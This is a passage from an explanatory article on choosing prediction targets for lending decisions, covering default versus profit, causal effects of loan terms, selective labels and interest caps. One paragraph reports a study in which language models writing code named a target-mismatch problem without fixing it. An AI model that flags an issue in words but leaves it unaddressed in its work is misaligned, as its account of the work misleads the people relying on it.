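| Share of original principal lost | 67% | 16% | 0% |
| Lender's gain or loss | −$6,441 | +$746 | +$2,480 |

The last row leaves out the lender's own borrowing and running costs. Even so, the difference between the two defaults is over $7,000, and Elena's loan earns a little money despite the default. Expected profits differ too:

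Dina: 0.80 × $2,480 − 0.20 × $6,441 ≈ $696

Elena: 0.80 × $2,480 + 0.20 × $746 ≈ $2,133

A perfect model of whether a borrower ever defaults would give both women the same score. If the model instead predicted default within two years, it would rate Elena as perfectly safe, because she would default after that.

### Default, loss, profit or the borrower's finances

| Target | Reason to use it | What it leaves out |
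|---|---|---|
| Any default | Simple, and lenders already record it | When the borrower defaults and how much she still owes |
| Default within two years | The lender has the answer sooner | Later defaults and the size of the loss |
| Share of principal lost | Separates small losses from large ones | Interest earned |
| Profit | Closest to many lenders' goal | Effects on the borrower |
| Borrower's financial condition | Shows whether she is better or worse off | The lender's return |

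Even "any default" needs a definition. In a large set of US credit scores used in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), a person counts as having defaulted if she leaves a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. This includes a borrower who repays her car loan but falls that far behind on a credit card. Her default could be a useful warning for a new lender, but it is a poor measure of how the car loan went.

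The examples of Dina and Elena count against a two-year limit, but waiting for complete records leaves the lender with older data. Hand studied a UK bank's 24-month personal loans. To learn how 5,000 loans ended, the bank would have to wait two years after making the last of them, and by then it would be on roughly its 40,000th customer. In his test, a complex model trained on early customers at first did better than a simple one, but its advantage was fading by about that point because the customers had changed. A shorter limit gives the lender more recent data but misses late defaults.

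Predicting profit solves some of these problems. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) compares default with annualised return for loans that investors fund through an online platform. Some defaulted loans earned more than repaid loans, which can happen if a borrower paying a high interest rate defaults late. The paper recommends predicting both default and return, since neither a low risk of default nor a high return guarantees the other.

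A target called "profit" can also leave out much of what a lender gains or loses. One simple measure in *Private Information, Credit Risk and Graph Structure in P2P Lending Networks* (2018) values a good loan at principal times interest and a defaulted loan at zero. Dina's and Elena's defaulted loans would both count as zero, although one loses the lender $6,441 and the other earns it $746.

The lender can also predict default first and account for gains and losses afterwards, as in the first section's break-even calculation. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) does this for a lender's total expected loss. Separating the two steps lets the lender check each estimate on its own. For Dina and Elena, the lender would also need to estimate when a default is likely, because the timing determines how much principal is left to recover.

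### Outcomes missing from the target

In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the problem of predicting one outcome when a decision depends on several. A model for criminal sentencing might predict whether someone will reoffend, but a judge also considers remorse, personal culpability and what punishment the person deserves. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn against concluding that an algorithm makes better decisions than people just because it does better on one outcome, since it might do worse on the others.

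A lending model that predicts only repayment leaves out the loan's effect on the borrower. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, studied credit scoring in Nairobi for nine months. Critics have accused Kenya's digital lenders of charging more than 100% interest a year and publicly shaming people who owe them money. Some borrowers pay off one digital loan by taking out another. The first lender's records would then show a successful loan, and a model trained on repayment would learn to favor similar borrowers.

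Customers and regulators don't have to share a lender's goal, even if the lender argues that, as a business, it should make profit the target. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who disagree with the overall goal won't find a model acceptable just because it serves that goal well.

The borrower's condition is hard to measure. Default on any account, including debts to other lenders, captures part of it. A lender could also check whether borrowers soon take out further loans, or survey a sample of them a year later. Even if these data are too sparse to train a model, they could show whether a model that raises profits is leaving borrowers worse off.

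### How to check a proxy

Lenders often have good reasons to use proxies. The outcome they would prefer to predict may be years away or cost too much to measure, or another company may hold the data. A new lender may have no repayment records. One consultant told Mwesigwa and colleagues that such lenders start with scorecards based on experts' hypotheses, or "guesswork, but expert guesswork". Once borrowers start repaying or defaulting, the lender can replace the guesses with repayment data.

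If the preferred measure exists for even a few cases, the team can compare the proxy with it. An interviewee in the study by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to identify struggling readers on an online learning platform, but had proper test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team used pupils' work in an early lesson as a proxy and checked it against those scores. CarCorp could have compared credit scores with the financing decisions that a few dealers shared. If those dealers often financed people with scores below 500, the cut-off was a bad proxy.

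Passi and Barocas explain that if the training and test data contain the same labelling mistakes, a model can reproduce them and still appear accurate. In Kenya, many lenders identify borrowers by phone number, but phone companies reassign unused numbers. An engineer told Mwesigwa and colleagues about numbers that had belonged to six or seven people. One person's default could therefore end up in another's history, and measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the error.

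The target can also be less accurate for one group than for another, or harder to predict from the available data. Sometimes a lender can find a less discriminatory target, just as it can find a less discriminatory algorithm. Passi and Barocas write that the choice of target can create unfairness but can also be a way to avoid it.

Reading individual cases can reveal problems that averages don't show. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had former teachers read printed student essays and explain the grade each had received. Another, working with a vet, revised the definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times. A lender could give its collections staff a few dozen files labelled "bad" and ask which borrowers actually caused serious losses. If the staff keep separating people like Dina from people like Elena, the target is too crude. It's also a bad sign if moving the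 definition of default from three months to four changes many of the lender's decisions, or if the team's main argument for a target is that it's easy to predict.

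## Estimate how repayment depends on the offer

Whether an applicant will repay depends on the terms of the loan, but a model that predicts default gives each applicant a single risk. A borrower could repay $10,000 at 15% interest with one payment of $11,500 after a year, or with payments of $346.65 a month for three years. Someone who couldn't make the single payment might manage the monthly ones.

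### One applicant, several possible outcomes

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Y(d) is what would happen to the applicant under action d, such as a particular offer, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. If Y($10,000) = 1 and Y($6,000) = 0, she would default on the larger loan but repay the smaller one. The lender never sees both outcomes. If it lends her $10,000, it learns Y($10,000) but not Y($6,000).

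The lender can still estimate average outcomes for groups of similar people. Raji and colleagues write such an average as E[Y(d) | X], the expected outcome of action d for people with features X. In lending, it is the default rate these people would have if they all received offer d.

An ordinary default model estimates the default rate under the mix of offers that similar people received in the past, not how repayment depends on the offer. If loan officers gave large loans mostly to applicants with steady incomes and small loans mostly to those with irregular incomes, the model would estimate the first group's default rate mostly under large loans and the second group's mostly under small ones.

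| | Large loans | Defaults | Small loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Irregular income | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

A model that uses only the type of income would estimate a 32% risk of default for irregular earners, because 32 of the 100 defaulted. That estimate is perfectly calibrated for the old mix of loans. If the lender then gave all irregular earners large loans, and the two groups of irregular earners differed only in loan size, 40% would default.

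Adding loan size to the model doesn't automatically solve the problem. In the bottom row, small loans have more defaults than large ones because the officers gave them to riskier people. To see that smaller loans reduce defaults, the lender has to compare people with the same type of income. Even that comparison could be misleading if the officers relied on something they didn't record, such as how an applicant explained a late payment.

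### Ranking people by risk or by effect

Raji and colleagues contrast two rules for deciding who should receive an action. Here Y(1) is the outcome with the action, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and t is a threshold:

Risk rule: act if E[Y(0) | X] > t

Effect rule: act if E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

The effect rule as written works for outcomes the lender wants to increase, such as repayment. For default, the benefit is the reduction, Y(0) − Y(1). Suppose a lender can afford to ease the payments of one of three borrowers.

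| Borrower | Default risk without relief | Default risk with relief | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Grace | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Hana | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

The risk rule selects Farah, while the effect rule selects Grace, for whom relief prevents four times as many defaults on average.

One might still prefer the risk rule because it puts the worst-off first and because baseline risk is easier to estimate than an action's effect. Many US homelessness services rank people with a questionnaire meant to estimate how likely they are to become homeless again without more help. Raji and colleagues want organisations to debate this choice openly instead of adopting it along with a tool, though they don't call it wrong. They also point out that the worst-off may need a different action if the current one does little for them. Farah, for example, might need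 a smaller debt more than she needs smaller payments.

### When a prediction is enough

Raji and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Everyone knows what an umbrella does, so a rain forecast is enough to decide. Similarly, a lender with only one possible offer knows what it earns from a rejection, so to judge its own profit it needs only the probability of repayment on that offer. Past loans on the same terms are the right data for estimating that probability, but the lender still doesn't know what a rejection would do to the applicant.

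When several actions are possible, even a perfect prediction can be a poor guide to choosing among them. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2024) study a model that fits a college trying to keep its students. Suppose a student returns for a second year only if she has enough time to study and knows enough calculus. A quarter of students lack the time and a quarter lack the calculus, independently of each other. In a typical group of 16 students, nine have both, three lack only time, three lack only calculus, and one lacks both.

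A perfect dropout prediction would identify the seven students who won't return. Tutoring all seven in calculus would keep only three. A calculus test would predict dropout less accurately, but tutoring the four students it identifies would keep the same three at a lower cost.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version for yes-or-no outcomes. If the college can make only one measurement, predicting the outcome is the best basis for choosing an action only when the same action works for everyone. They assume that the decision-maker already knows what each action does, but lenders often don't. A borrower might miss payments because they are too large, because they fall due before payday or because she'll never be able to clear the debt. A lender who knows only that she has a 30% risk of default can't tell which of these problems she faces.

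### Who accepts an offer, and what the terms do to them

If a lender raises its interest rate and more borrowers default, there are two possible explanations. Safer applicants may have gone elsewhere, leaving a riskier group, which economists call adverse selection. Or the higher rate may have made the same people less likely to repay, which economists call moral hazard even when borrowers can't afford the payments. Cutting the rate after people have accepted could help with moral hazard, but it wouldn't change who accepted.

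Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two with about 58,000 letters to former customers of a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. The lender randomly varied the interest rate in the letter, the rate in the contract, and whether the customer could keep the contract rate on future loans for a year if she stayed in good standing. Customers learned about any cut in the contract rate, and about the promise on future loans, only after the lender had approved their applications.

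Some people therefore accepted different advertised rates but received the same contract. Any difference in their repayment must come from who accepted each rate. Among people who accepted the same advertised rate but received different contracts, any difference must come from the contract terms.

Of the 57,533 people who received letters, 5,028 applied and 4,348 borrowed. The promise of cheaper future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure. About 12% of loans went to collection, and the promise cut that by 2.5 percentage points. The contract rate had a much weaker effect, and Karlan and Zinman found no statistically significant evidence that people who accepted higher advertised rates were worse risks.

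The strongest result therefore came from the price of the next loan, which a list of the current loan's terms would omit. The finding may not apply to new applicants, because everyone in the experiment had borrowed from this lender before and had a good repayment history. The lender also wrote to about 8,000 strangers, but only three responded.

### Do larger loans cause more defaults?

The break-even formula in the first section used the same default risk for an applicant whatever the loan size. Two studies of US borrowers suggest that this risk changes with loan size, but in opposite directions.

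*Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending* (Adams, Einav and Levin, 2007) uses records from a used-car company that lent to customers with poor credit. Over half of its loans ended in default. The company changed its prices and minimum down payments for reasons unrelated to any individual customer, so similar people got loans of different sizes. The 2009 published version estimates that borrowing $1,000 more raises the same person's chance of default by 16%, compared with 17% in the 2007 draft. This is a relative increase, so a 50% risk would become about 58%.

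Dobbie and Skiba (2013), in *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, found the reverse for payday loans, which are small loans with annual rates above 400%, due on the borrower's next payday. Some lenders offered up to half of a customer's two-week pay, rounded down to a multiple of $50. Someone earning $590 could borrow $250, while someone earning $610 could borrow $300. People just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise similar, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from the loan size. Dobbie and Skiba combined this comparison with a similar one in other states and estimated that a $50 larger loan lowers the chance of default by 17% to 33%.

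Yet borrowers who chose larger loans defaulted more often. In the stores that lent in $50 steps, each extra $50 borrowed was associated with a default rate 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points higher. A model trained on those records would predict more defaults on larger loans, but a lender that responded by shrinking everyone's loan might cause more defaults.

The two studies may both be right. An extra $1,000 on a car loan means higher payments for years, while an extra $50 for two weeks may get someone through a shortage of cash. But a lender that used an estimate from the wrong market could be wrong about whether larger loans make repayment more or less likely.

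### Later payments and smaller debts

Changing when payments fall due has produced equally mixed results. Field, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?*, studied 845 women in Kolkata who borrowed about $90 to $225. Randomly chosen groups could wait two months before their first payment, while the rest began after the usual two weeks. Those who could wait were more than three times as likely to default, but nearly three years later their businesses were earning 41% more per week on average.

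Interviews suggest why delaying the first repayment could raise both default and borrowers' incomes. Borrowers who had to start repaying at once set aside some of the loan for the first instalments. A tailor's household that was given the delay spent its whole loan on the business, including a sewing machine, but finished repaying 24 weeks late. A lender trying to minimize default would drop the delay, while one that measured borrowers' incomes might keep it.

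Field and colleagues also calculated that the lender could break even by offering existing clients a choice between the usual loan at 17.5% interest and the delayed one at 37%, but only if the higher rate didn't itself cause more defaults. Even a modest rise in defaults from the higher rate, or an influx of riskier new clients, would make the delayed loan unprofitable.

Other lenders have let borrowers choose when to skip a payment. Stockholm University's *Repayment flexibility in credit contracts boosts small firms* (2024) summarizes an experiment in Bangladesh in which small businesses with this option defaulted less. *Give Me a Pass* (Brune, Giné and Karlan, 2022; last revised May 2025) reports that defaults rose when a similar option was tried in Colombia. In India, according to the International Growth Centre, the lender Sonata let clients take a three-month break if they gave a month's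 notice. Brune and colleagues report that repayment improved. *Repayment frequency and default in microfinance* compares weekly with monthly payments, also in India.

| Change in timing | Borrowers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| First payment after two months | Mostly existing clients in Kolkata | More than tripled |
| Two optional delays in a year | Existing clients in Bangladesh with good records | Fell |
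| Three optional delays in a year | New clients in Colombia | Rose |
| Optional three-month break, arranged in advance | Indian clients who had finished group loans | Fell |
| Monthly instead of weekly payments | Indian microfinance clients | No significant change |

Brune and colleagues think the borrowers' experience may explain part of the difference, since the lender in Bangladesh chose people who had already shown they would repay. Experience can't be the whole explanation, because in Kolkata the increase in defaults was concentrated among existing clients. But those clients received the delay automatically and could not choose when to use it.

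The Colombian study also surprised some borrowers with new terms, as Karlan and Zinman had. Of 1,893 people who accepted a standard loan, the lender switched 971 to the flexible one when it paid out the money. The switched borrowers repaid about as well as people who had applied for the flexible loan, so the flexibility itself, rather than the kind of people it attracted, seems to have caused the extra defaults.

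In *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress*, Dobbie and Song (2019) tested whether lower monthly payments help most when people are already in trouble. They studied 78,438 Americans who had contacted a credit counselling agency about their credit card debts. The agency offered everyone a repayment plan and gave a random group a more generous one. That plan lowered the monthly payment by up to $92 more than the standard plan did, and cancelled up to $4,302 more in interest at the end.

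Because the generous plan contained both kinds of relief, the random assignment alone couldn't separate their effects. But each card company offered a different combination, so Dobbie and Song compared people who held the same cards but owed different shares of their debt on each. This comparison works only if the way people spread their debt is unrelated to how they respond to relief.

Among the most indebted borrowers, the largest interest reduction raised the share who completed the plan by 4.4 percentage points and cut bankruptcies by 3.5 points, although the borrowers wouldn't receive it for three to five years. Lower payments had no detectable benefit, and the largest payment reduction increased bankruptcies by 2.3 points. The lower payments stretched the plans by about four months on average, which left more time for a job loss or another setback.

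According to the American Economic Association's *How to cure a debt hangover* (2020), the lenders probably came out about even, because more borrowers repaid but each owed less. Dobbie suggests that lenders and borrowers could both gain if lenders got better at finding people who would repay only with help. The effect rule is meant to identify these people, while a default score would group them with people who would default either way.

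### Four ways to estimate the effect of an offer

Because results vary so much between groups of borrowers, a lender usually needs estimates for its own applicants. It can get them in four main ways.

| Method | Main assumption | Cost to applicants and lender | If similar people never received the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized offers | Later applicants will respond like those in the trial | Chance decides who gets the worse terms, and the lender makes some loans it expects to lose money on | The trial has to include the offer and these people |
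| Sharp cut-offs in existing rules | People just above and just below are alike | Nothing beyond the existing rule | No evidence about people far from the cut-off |
| Bandit algorithms | Results arrive soon and stay valid | Usually fewer bad offers than in a fixed trial, but early applicants still get some | The algorithm has to try the offer, and may drop it too early |
| Past decisions | The records include everything that affected both the offer and repayment | No new loans, but a wrong estimate can harm later applicants and the lender | Any estimate is a guess based on different people |

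Randomized trials need the weakest assumptions but can be expensive. At a default risk of 20%, a loan to the applicant from the first section would lose the lender $200 on average. The lender would break even at 17.6%, so it might want to check whether people like her really default 20% of the time. It would need to make about 1,100 loans to get a margin of error small enough to distinguish the two rates, at an expected loss of around $220,000. Test loans of $1,000 would be much cheaper, but they would measure Y($1,000), and the lender needs to know Y($10,000).

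The experiment can also harm applicants. Karlan and Zinman's lender never charged anyone more than the usual rate, which protected customers but meant that the trial provided no evidence about higher rates. Lending to people who would normally be rejected is harder to make safe, because they may default. This lender's methods with defaulters included frequent phone calls, court summonses and taking money from their wages.

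Cut-offs are cheaper because the lender only has to study a rule it already uses. They work best when the rule changes the loan's terms, as with the payday loans. If the cut-off separates approval from rejection, the lender can't learn how people below it would have repaid. The cut-off can still be used to measure how getting a loan affects people near it, if someone can follow the finances of both groups. Applicants must also be unable to move themselves across the cut-off, for instance by overstating their pay.

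Bandit algorithms learn while they make decisions. A lender might start by offering $4,000, $6,000 and $10,000 equally often, then make the more successful offers increasingly often. Thompson sampling, a common version, chooses each offer with the probability that it's the best one, given the results so far.

Slow repayment is a serious problem for this method because, if the target is default within two years, the lender has to wait two years for the first complete results. If it reacted to early missed payments instead, it would overlook late defaults like Elena's. An algorithm trained only to maximize profit may also learn to charge more to people who don't shop around.

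The last method uses decisions the lender has already made. In the table of steady and irregular earners, only 20 of the 100 steady earners received small loans, so each of those 20 stands for five people. Each of the 80 irregular earners with small loans stands for 1.25. Counting the defaults with these weights estimates what would happen if everyone received a small loan:

(1 × 5 + 24 × 1.25) / 200 = 35 / 200 = 17.5%

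The same calculation for large loans gives (8 × 1.25 + 8 × 5) / 200 = 25%. Small loans therefore reduce the default rate from 25% to 17.5%, even though the unweighted rate was higher for small loans (25%) than for large ones (16%).

If the officers had never given a small loan to a steady earner, there would be no such borrowers to weight. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Raji and colleagues explain that automated decisions usually have this problem, because a fixed rule treats everyone with the same features in the same way. A regression model would still estimate repayment for steady earners with small loans by extending the pattern it found in other people, and the lender might see no sign of this in the output. As a simple precaution, the lender can count how many past borrowers of each type received each offer and treat repayment as unknown for any combination that never occurred.

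### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

Rejected applicants have no repayment record on any offer, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants and six of those 60 default. If it had approved all 100, the default rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if all 40 rejected applicants had repaid, to 46%, if none had. Any more precise estimate depends on an assumption about those 40.

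Many lenders make that assumption through "reject inference". In a simple version, they train a model on approved applicants, use it to predict how the rejected ones would have repaid, and add those predictions to the training data as if they were real outcomes. This can be reasonable if the lender rejected people only for reasons in its records. But if a loan officer turned someone down because her documents looked forged and did not record why, the model will treat her like an approved applicant with the same income and credit history.

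Credit bureaus may have repayment records for rejected applicants who then borrowed elsewhere. But those loans had their own amounts, prices and repayment periods, so the records are evidence about a different offer. Applicants whom every lender rejected have no such records.

A lender whose loan officers differ in strictness can use those differences instead. If it assigns applications to officers at random, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict one would have rejected, and the lender can estimate how often those people repay. The lender can't learn this way about applicants whom even the most lenient officer would reject.

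To learn how applicants whom every lender rejects would repay, a lender has to approve some of them. It can limit the cost by choosing at random among applicants just below the cut-off, where the expected loss per loan is smallest. But those results won't show how people far below the cut-off would repay. To learn that, the lender has to make some loans with larger expected losses.

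## Choose among the offers, and judge when two are enough

With a default estimate for each offer, a lender can work out which one to make. The hypothetical applicant from the first section asked for $10,000 at 15%, and the lender rejected her because that loan would have lost $200 on average.

Suppose the lender also considers a smaller loan (B), a higher interest rate (C) and a longer repayment period (D), which gives the borrower two years instead of one to pay the same $11,500. The default risks are invented. The lender still recovers 30% of the principal after a default.

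| Offer | Terms | Gain if she repays | Loss if she defaults | Default risk | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 at 15%, due in one year | $1,500 | $7,000 | 20% | −$200 |
| B | $6,000 at 15%, due in one year | $900 | $4,200 | 12% | +$288 |
| C | $10,000 at 20%, due in one year | $2,000 | $7,000 | 25% | −$250 |
| D | $10,000 for $1,500 in interest, due in two years | $1,500 | $7,000 | 14% | +$310 |
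| Rejection | No loan | – | – | – | $0 |

For B, the calculation is 0.88 × $900 − 0.12 × $4,200 = $288. A lender that can only approve or reject A turns this applicant away, although it could make money by lending to her under B or D.

In potential-outcomes notation, the lender chooses the offer d with the highest E[u(d, Y(d)) | X], where u is what the lender gains or loses. The d appears twice because an offer changes both the amounts at stake and the chance of default.

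### What happens if every offer gets the same risk

If the lender used a single default risk of 20% for all four offers, it would get a very different ranking.

| Offer | Expected profit if the risk is always 20% | Expected profit at the offer's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$200 | −$200 |
| B | −$120 | +$288 |
| C | +$200 | −$250 |
| D | −$200 | +$310 |

The lender would now choose C, expecting to earn $200, but would lose $250. A lender that considered only A would have rejected her and lost nothing, so adding actions left the lender worse off. The error also favors higher interest rates, because charging more always looks more profitable when the lender assumes that the rate never affects repayment. At 30% interest, the same calculation predicts a profit of $1,000.

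Programmers who use AI models to write code can run into a related problem. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested large language models on three high-stakes prediction tasks in which past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. Without guidance, the models wrote code that predicted a different outcome from the one the decision required. Adding guidance to the prompt solved this, but some responses mentioned the problem without addressing it in the code. A lender can run a quick check by changing the interest rate or loan amount in an application and seeing whether the predicted default risk changes.

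### How fragile the ranking is

D beats B by only $22, and changing a single assumption can reverse the order or turn either offer into a loss.

| Assumption changed | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$288 | +$310 |
| D's default risk is 15%, not 14% | +$288 | +$225 |
| The lender recovers 13% of the principal, not 30% | +$166 | +$72 |
| B's default risk is 22%, not 12% | −$222 | +$310 |
| The lender pays 3% a year for the money it lends | +$108 | −$290 |

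The lower recovery is realistic for some lenders. The car-finance company that Einav and colleagues studied recovered an average of about $1,200 after a default, on loans of around $9,000. It usually got the car back, but finding the borrower could be slow and expensive, and about a third of defaults followed a breakdown, theft or accident that reduced the car's value.

B's risk is set at 22% because Dobbie and Skiba found that smaller payday loans led to more defaults. If a smaller loan would also make this applicant more likely to default, it would be a mistake.

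B becomes a better offer than D once D's default risk passes about 14.3%. Estimating that risk to within a quarter of a percentage point would take more than 70,000 loans, but the lender has little reason to try, because choosing D over B when D's true risk is 15% loses only $63 of potential profit. Mistaking C for a profitable offer costs much more, so the lender should spend its testing budget on learning how the interest rate affects default.

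The cost of money is a more serious problem. The earlier calculations ignored it. That doesn't affect the comparison of A with C, because they tie up the same amount for the same time. But D ties up $10,000 for two years and becomes unprofitable if the lender pays more than 1.55% a year for its funds, while B stays profitable up to 4.8%. A real version of D would probably need monthly payments, which return some of the money sooner, or more interest, which might raise the default risk again.

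### What counts as the best offer

D comes first in the original table because the table measures profit per applicant. A lender with limited capital would care more about profit per dollar. With $60,000 and plenty of similar applicants, it would do better with B, because it could make ten loans like B and earn $2,880 within a year, or six like D and earn $1,860 over two years.

The applicant's interests could change the choice again. Suppose the lender counts each default as $2,000 of harm to the borrower, from collection calls and a damaged credit record. B's value falls to $48 and D's to $30, so B now comes out ahead. But this leaves out what the applicant gains from the loan, and $6,000 may do her very little good if she needs $10,000 for a new roof.

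Mitchell and colleagues point out that prediction-based systems usually assume progress towards the overall goal can be expressed as a single number that depends only on decisions and their outcomes. Assigning a cost of $2,000 to a default is one way to get such a number. People can reasonably disagree about the figure, and more repayment data won't settle the disagreement.

The law may also rule out some offers. President Trump and several members of Congress have proposed capping US credit card interest at 10%. Trump wanted the cap to start on January 20, 2026, but *Credit card cap* (Higham, 2026) reports that it was still only a proposal in November. Banks were then charging an average of 22.36% on card accounts that incurred interest.

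A 10% cap on the loans in the table would make C illegal and reduce B's expected profit to $24, assuming the same default risk. D would be unaffected because $1,500 over two years is 7.5% a year. If each loan also cost $100 to process, B would lose $76 and D would still earn $210. The lender could then profitably offer this applicant only the larger loan.

Illinois has capped consumer loans at 36% a year since 2021. Researchers who studied the cap argue in an American Banker opinion piece that its immediate effect was to deny people much-needed credit, because small loans need high interest rates to cover their fixed costs. To recover a $100 processing cost within a year, a lender has to charge 20% on a $500 loan but only 1% on a $10,000 loan. Woodstock Institute's *The Predatory Loan Prevention Act is Working* defends the cap and reports that it dramatically cut interest rates on nearly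 all types of consumer loan. Both claims could be true, since borrowers who still get loans may pay less while others get none. A lender can take the cap as given when calculating profit, but legislators can't use that calculation to judge whether the cap is a good idea.

### Borrowers care more about time than about interest

A lender earns nothing from an offer the applicant declines. In *Monthly Payment Targeting and the Demand for Maturity* (2019), Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer studied which terms matter most to people borrowing for a car. Their data cover 2.4 million borrowers and 319 lenders, mostly credit unions.

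Many of these lenders changed their terms sharply at certain credit scores, so a person with a score of 601 might get a lower rate and a longer repayment period than someone with 599. Argyle and colleagues compared people on either side of these cut-offs. The rate and the repayment period often changed at the same score, but by different amounts at different lenders, and they used those differences to separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the repayment period.

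Cutting the interest rate by a tenth made approved applicants about one percentage point more likely to take the loan, while making the repayment period a tenth longer made them 8.3 points more likely. People also borrowed more when they had more time to repay. For a $20,000 loan at 5% over five years, the estimates imply that six extra months would raise the amount borrowed to $21,708, while a rate of 4.5% would raise it only to about $20,338.

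The monthly payments help explain why.

| $20,000 loan | Monthly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% over 60 months | $377 | $2,645 |
| 4.5% over 60 months | $373 | $2,372 |
| 5% over 66 months | $347 | $2,917 |

The lower rate saves the borrower $273 but reduces her payment by less than $5 a month. The longer period costs her $272 more but reduces the payment by $30 a month. If she borrows $21,708 over 66 months, she pays $377 a month, the same as before.

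Argyle and colleagues conclude that many people choose a monthly payment and then borrow as much as it allows. Payments clustered at round numbers such as $200, $300 and $400. This pattern also appeared among people with high credit scores, who were less likely to be short of credit, so a shortage of cash may explain only some of it.

These results suggest that the applicant would probably like D. But borrowers who got better terms defaulted about as often as those who didn't, possibly because they used the better terms to borrow more. This is a reason to doubt that extra time would cut this applicant's default risk from 20% to 14%, especially if the lender let her increase the loan.

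### What adding up the profits assumes

To compare two lending rules, one would normally add up the expected profit from each applicant under each rule. Mitchell and colleagues explain that this assumes decisions can be evaluated separately, symmetrically and simultaneously. All three assumptions can fail in lending, however many offers the lender can make.

Judging decisions separately means assuming that a decision about one person doesn't affect the outcome for anyone else. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a family in which denying one member a loan affects whether another can repay hers. If the lender rejects our applicant and her sister lends her money, the sister may fall behind on her own loan. The assumption also fails when capital is limited, because each loan leaves less money for other applicants. Mitchell and colleagues compare the assumption to utilitarianism, which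 treats a society's welfare as the sum of its members' welfare.

Symmetry means that the same result counts equally no matter who experiences it. Suppose two people each accept B and repay it. One needed exactly $6,000, while the other needed $10,000 for a training course that she now can't afford. Both loans count as equally successful in the lender's total.

Judging decisions simultaneously means treating all applications as one batch and ignoring what happens later. But a lender can learn about someone by making a small loan. Suppose people who repay B have only a 12% risk of default on a later $10,000 loan at 15%. That loan would earn $480 on average, and 88% of B's borrowers would qualify for it, so B would be worth $288 + $422 = $710. On the same assumptions, A's first loan would still lose money, but the lender would also have to count the follow-up loans.

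Applicants may also change their behaviour. D charges the same interest as A but gives people twice as long to pay, so a lender that offers D only to those who just miss the cut-off for A gives riskier customers a better deal. Once people find out, some who would have qualified for A may try to look slightly riskier. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Harcourt showing that prediction-based decisions can backfire when people respond this way.

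### The case for fewer options

The strongest practical reason to have fewer offers is that each needs its own evidence. Suppose a lender has enough money for 1,000 test loans, and every offer is as bad as A, with a 20% default risk and an average loss of $200. If the lender tests one offer, it has only a 3% chance of appearing profitable by luck. If the lender splits the loans among four offers, the chance that at least one will appear profitable rises to 54%. On average, the best-looking of the four will seem to earn about $20.

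Choosing the offer with the highest estimate favours offers whose risk the lender has underestimated. The lender could test the chosen offer again on new borrowers, or adopt an offer only if it beats rejecting the applicant by a wide margin. Both precautions cost money, and a lender with 60 possible offers would need them far more than a lender with two.

Simple rules are also easier to check and explain. If there is only one offer, an auditor can examine the cut-off and the people on either side of it, but with four she also has to work out why one person was offered B and another D. Staff who can choose the terms may favour people they like, or give worse offers to people who seem unlikely to object. Raji and colleagues note that organisations often adopt standardised assessments partly to reduce arbitrary differences between decisions. But a lender can have several offers without letting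 staff choose freely among them, for example by writing down which applicants get which offer.

More options also make it easier to overcharge people. If a borrower looks only at the monthly payment, a lender could change the $20,000 loan above from 5% over 60 months to 8.2% over 66 months. She would still pay about $377 a month, but her total interest would rise from $2,645 to around $4,915. A model that maximizes profit could find combinations like this even if no one intended to mislead her.

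From 2011, Chile required banks to show a simpler, standard contract to anyone borrowing less than a certain amount. It left out unnecessary insurance and stated the total cost clearly, but borrowers could still choose a different contract. In 2012, the government extended the clearer cost information to all loans. *Removing the Fine Print* (Kulkarni, Truffa and Iberti, 2020) compared borrowers just below and just above the cut-off. In the first year, those who saw the standard contract were 14.4 percentage points less likely to fall behind on payments, a drop of 40%.

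But once everyone had the clearer information, the standard contract made no statistically significant difference near the cut-off, so Kulkarni and colleagues credit the information for the improvement. Borrowers near the cut-off, however, were borrowing around $40,000, compared with an average loan of $3,400, and were probably better educated than most borrowers. In a broader comparison, which needs stronger assumptions, standard contracts reduced late payment by about ten points in neighbourhoods where the average adult hadn't finished high school. In neighbourhoods with more education, clearer information had a similar effect, while standard contracts had no significant effect.

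This is good evidence for removing features that borrowers don't understand, but weaker evidence for offering only one loan. The standard contract made the small print uniform but still let banks set different interest rates. According to the World Bank's *Removing the fine print*, a summary by the same researchers, less educated borrowers didn't get better prices from either reform, and the differences between their interest rates grew.

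A lender can also consider many offers and show the applicant only one or two. In *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues (2010) studied letters to 53,194 former customers of a South African lender, some showing one example loan and others showing four. Showing one loan instead of four increased the number of people who borrowed by as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by about a quarter, or two percentage points.

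Bertrand and colleagues think the longer list may have led people to put off the decision or think harder about it. But borrowing more doesn't necessarily mean borrowing well, and including a photo of a woman had about the same effect as shortening the list. The experiment shows that a short list can sell loans, so lenders have reason to like it and regulators have reason to be careful.

### An experiment in narrowing people's choices

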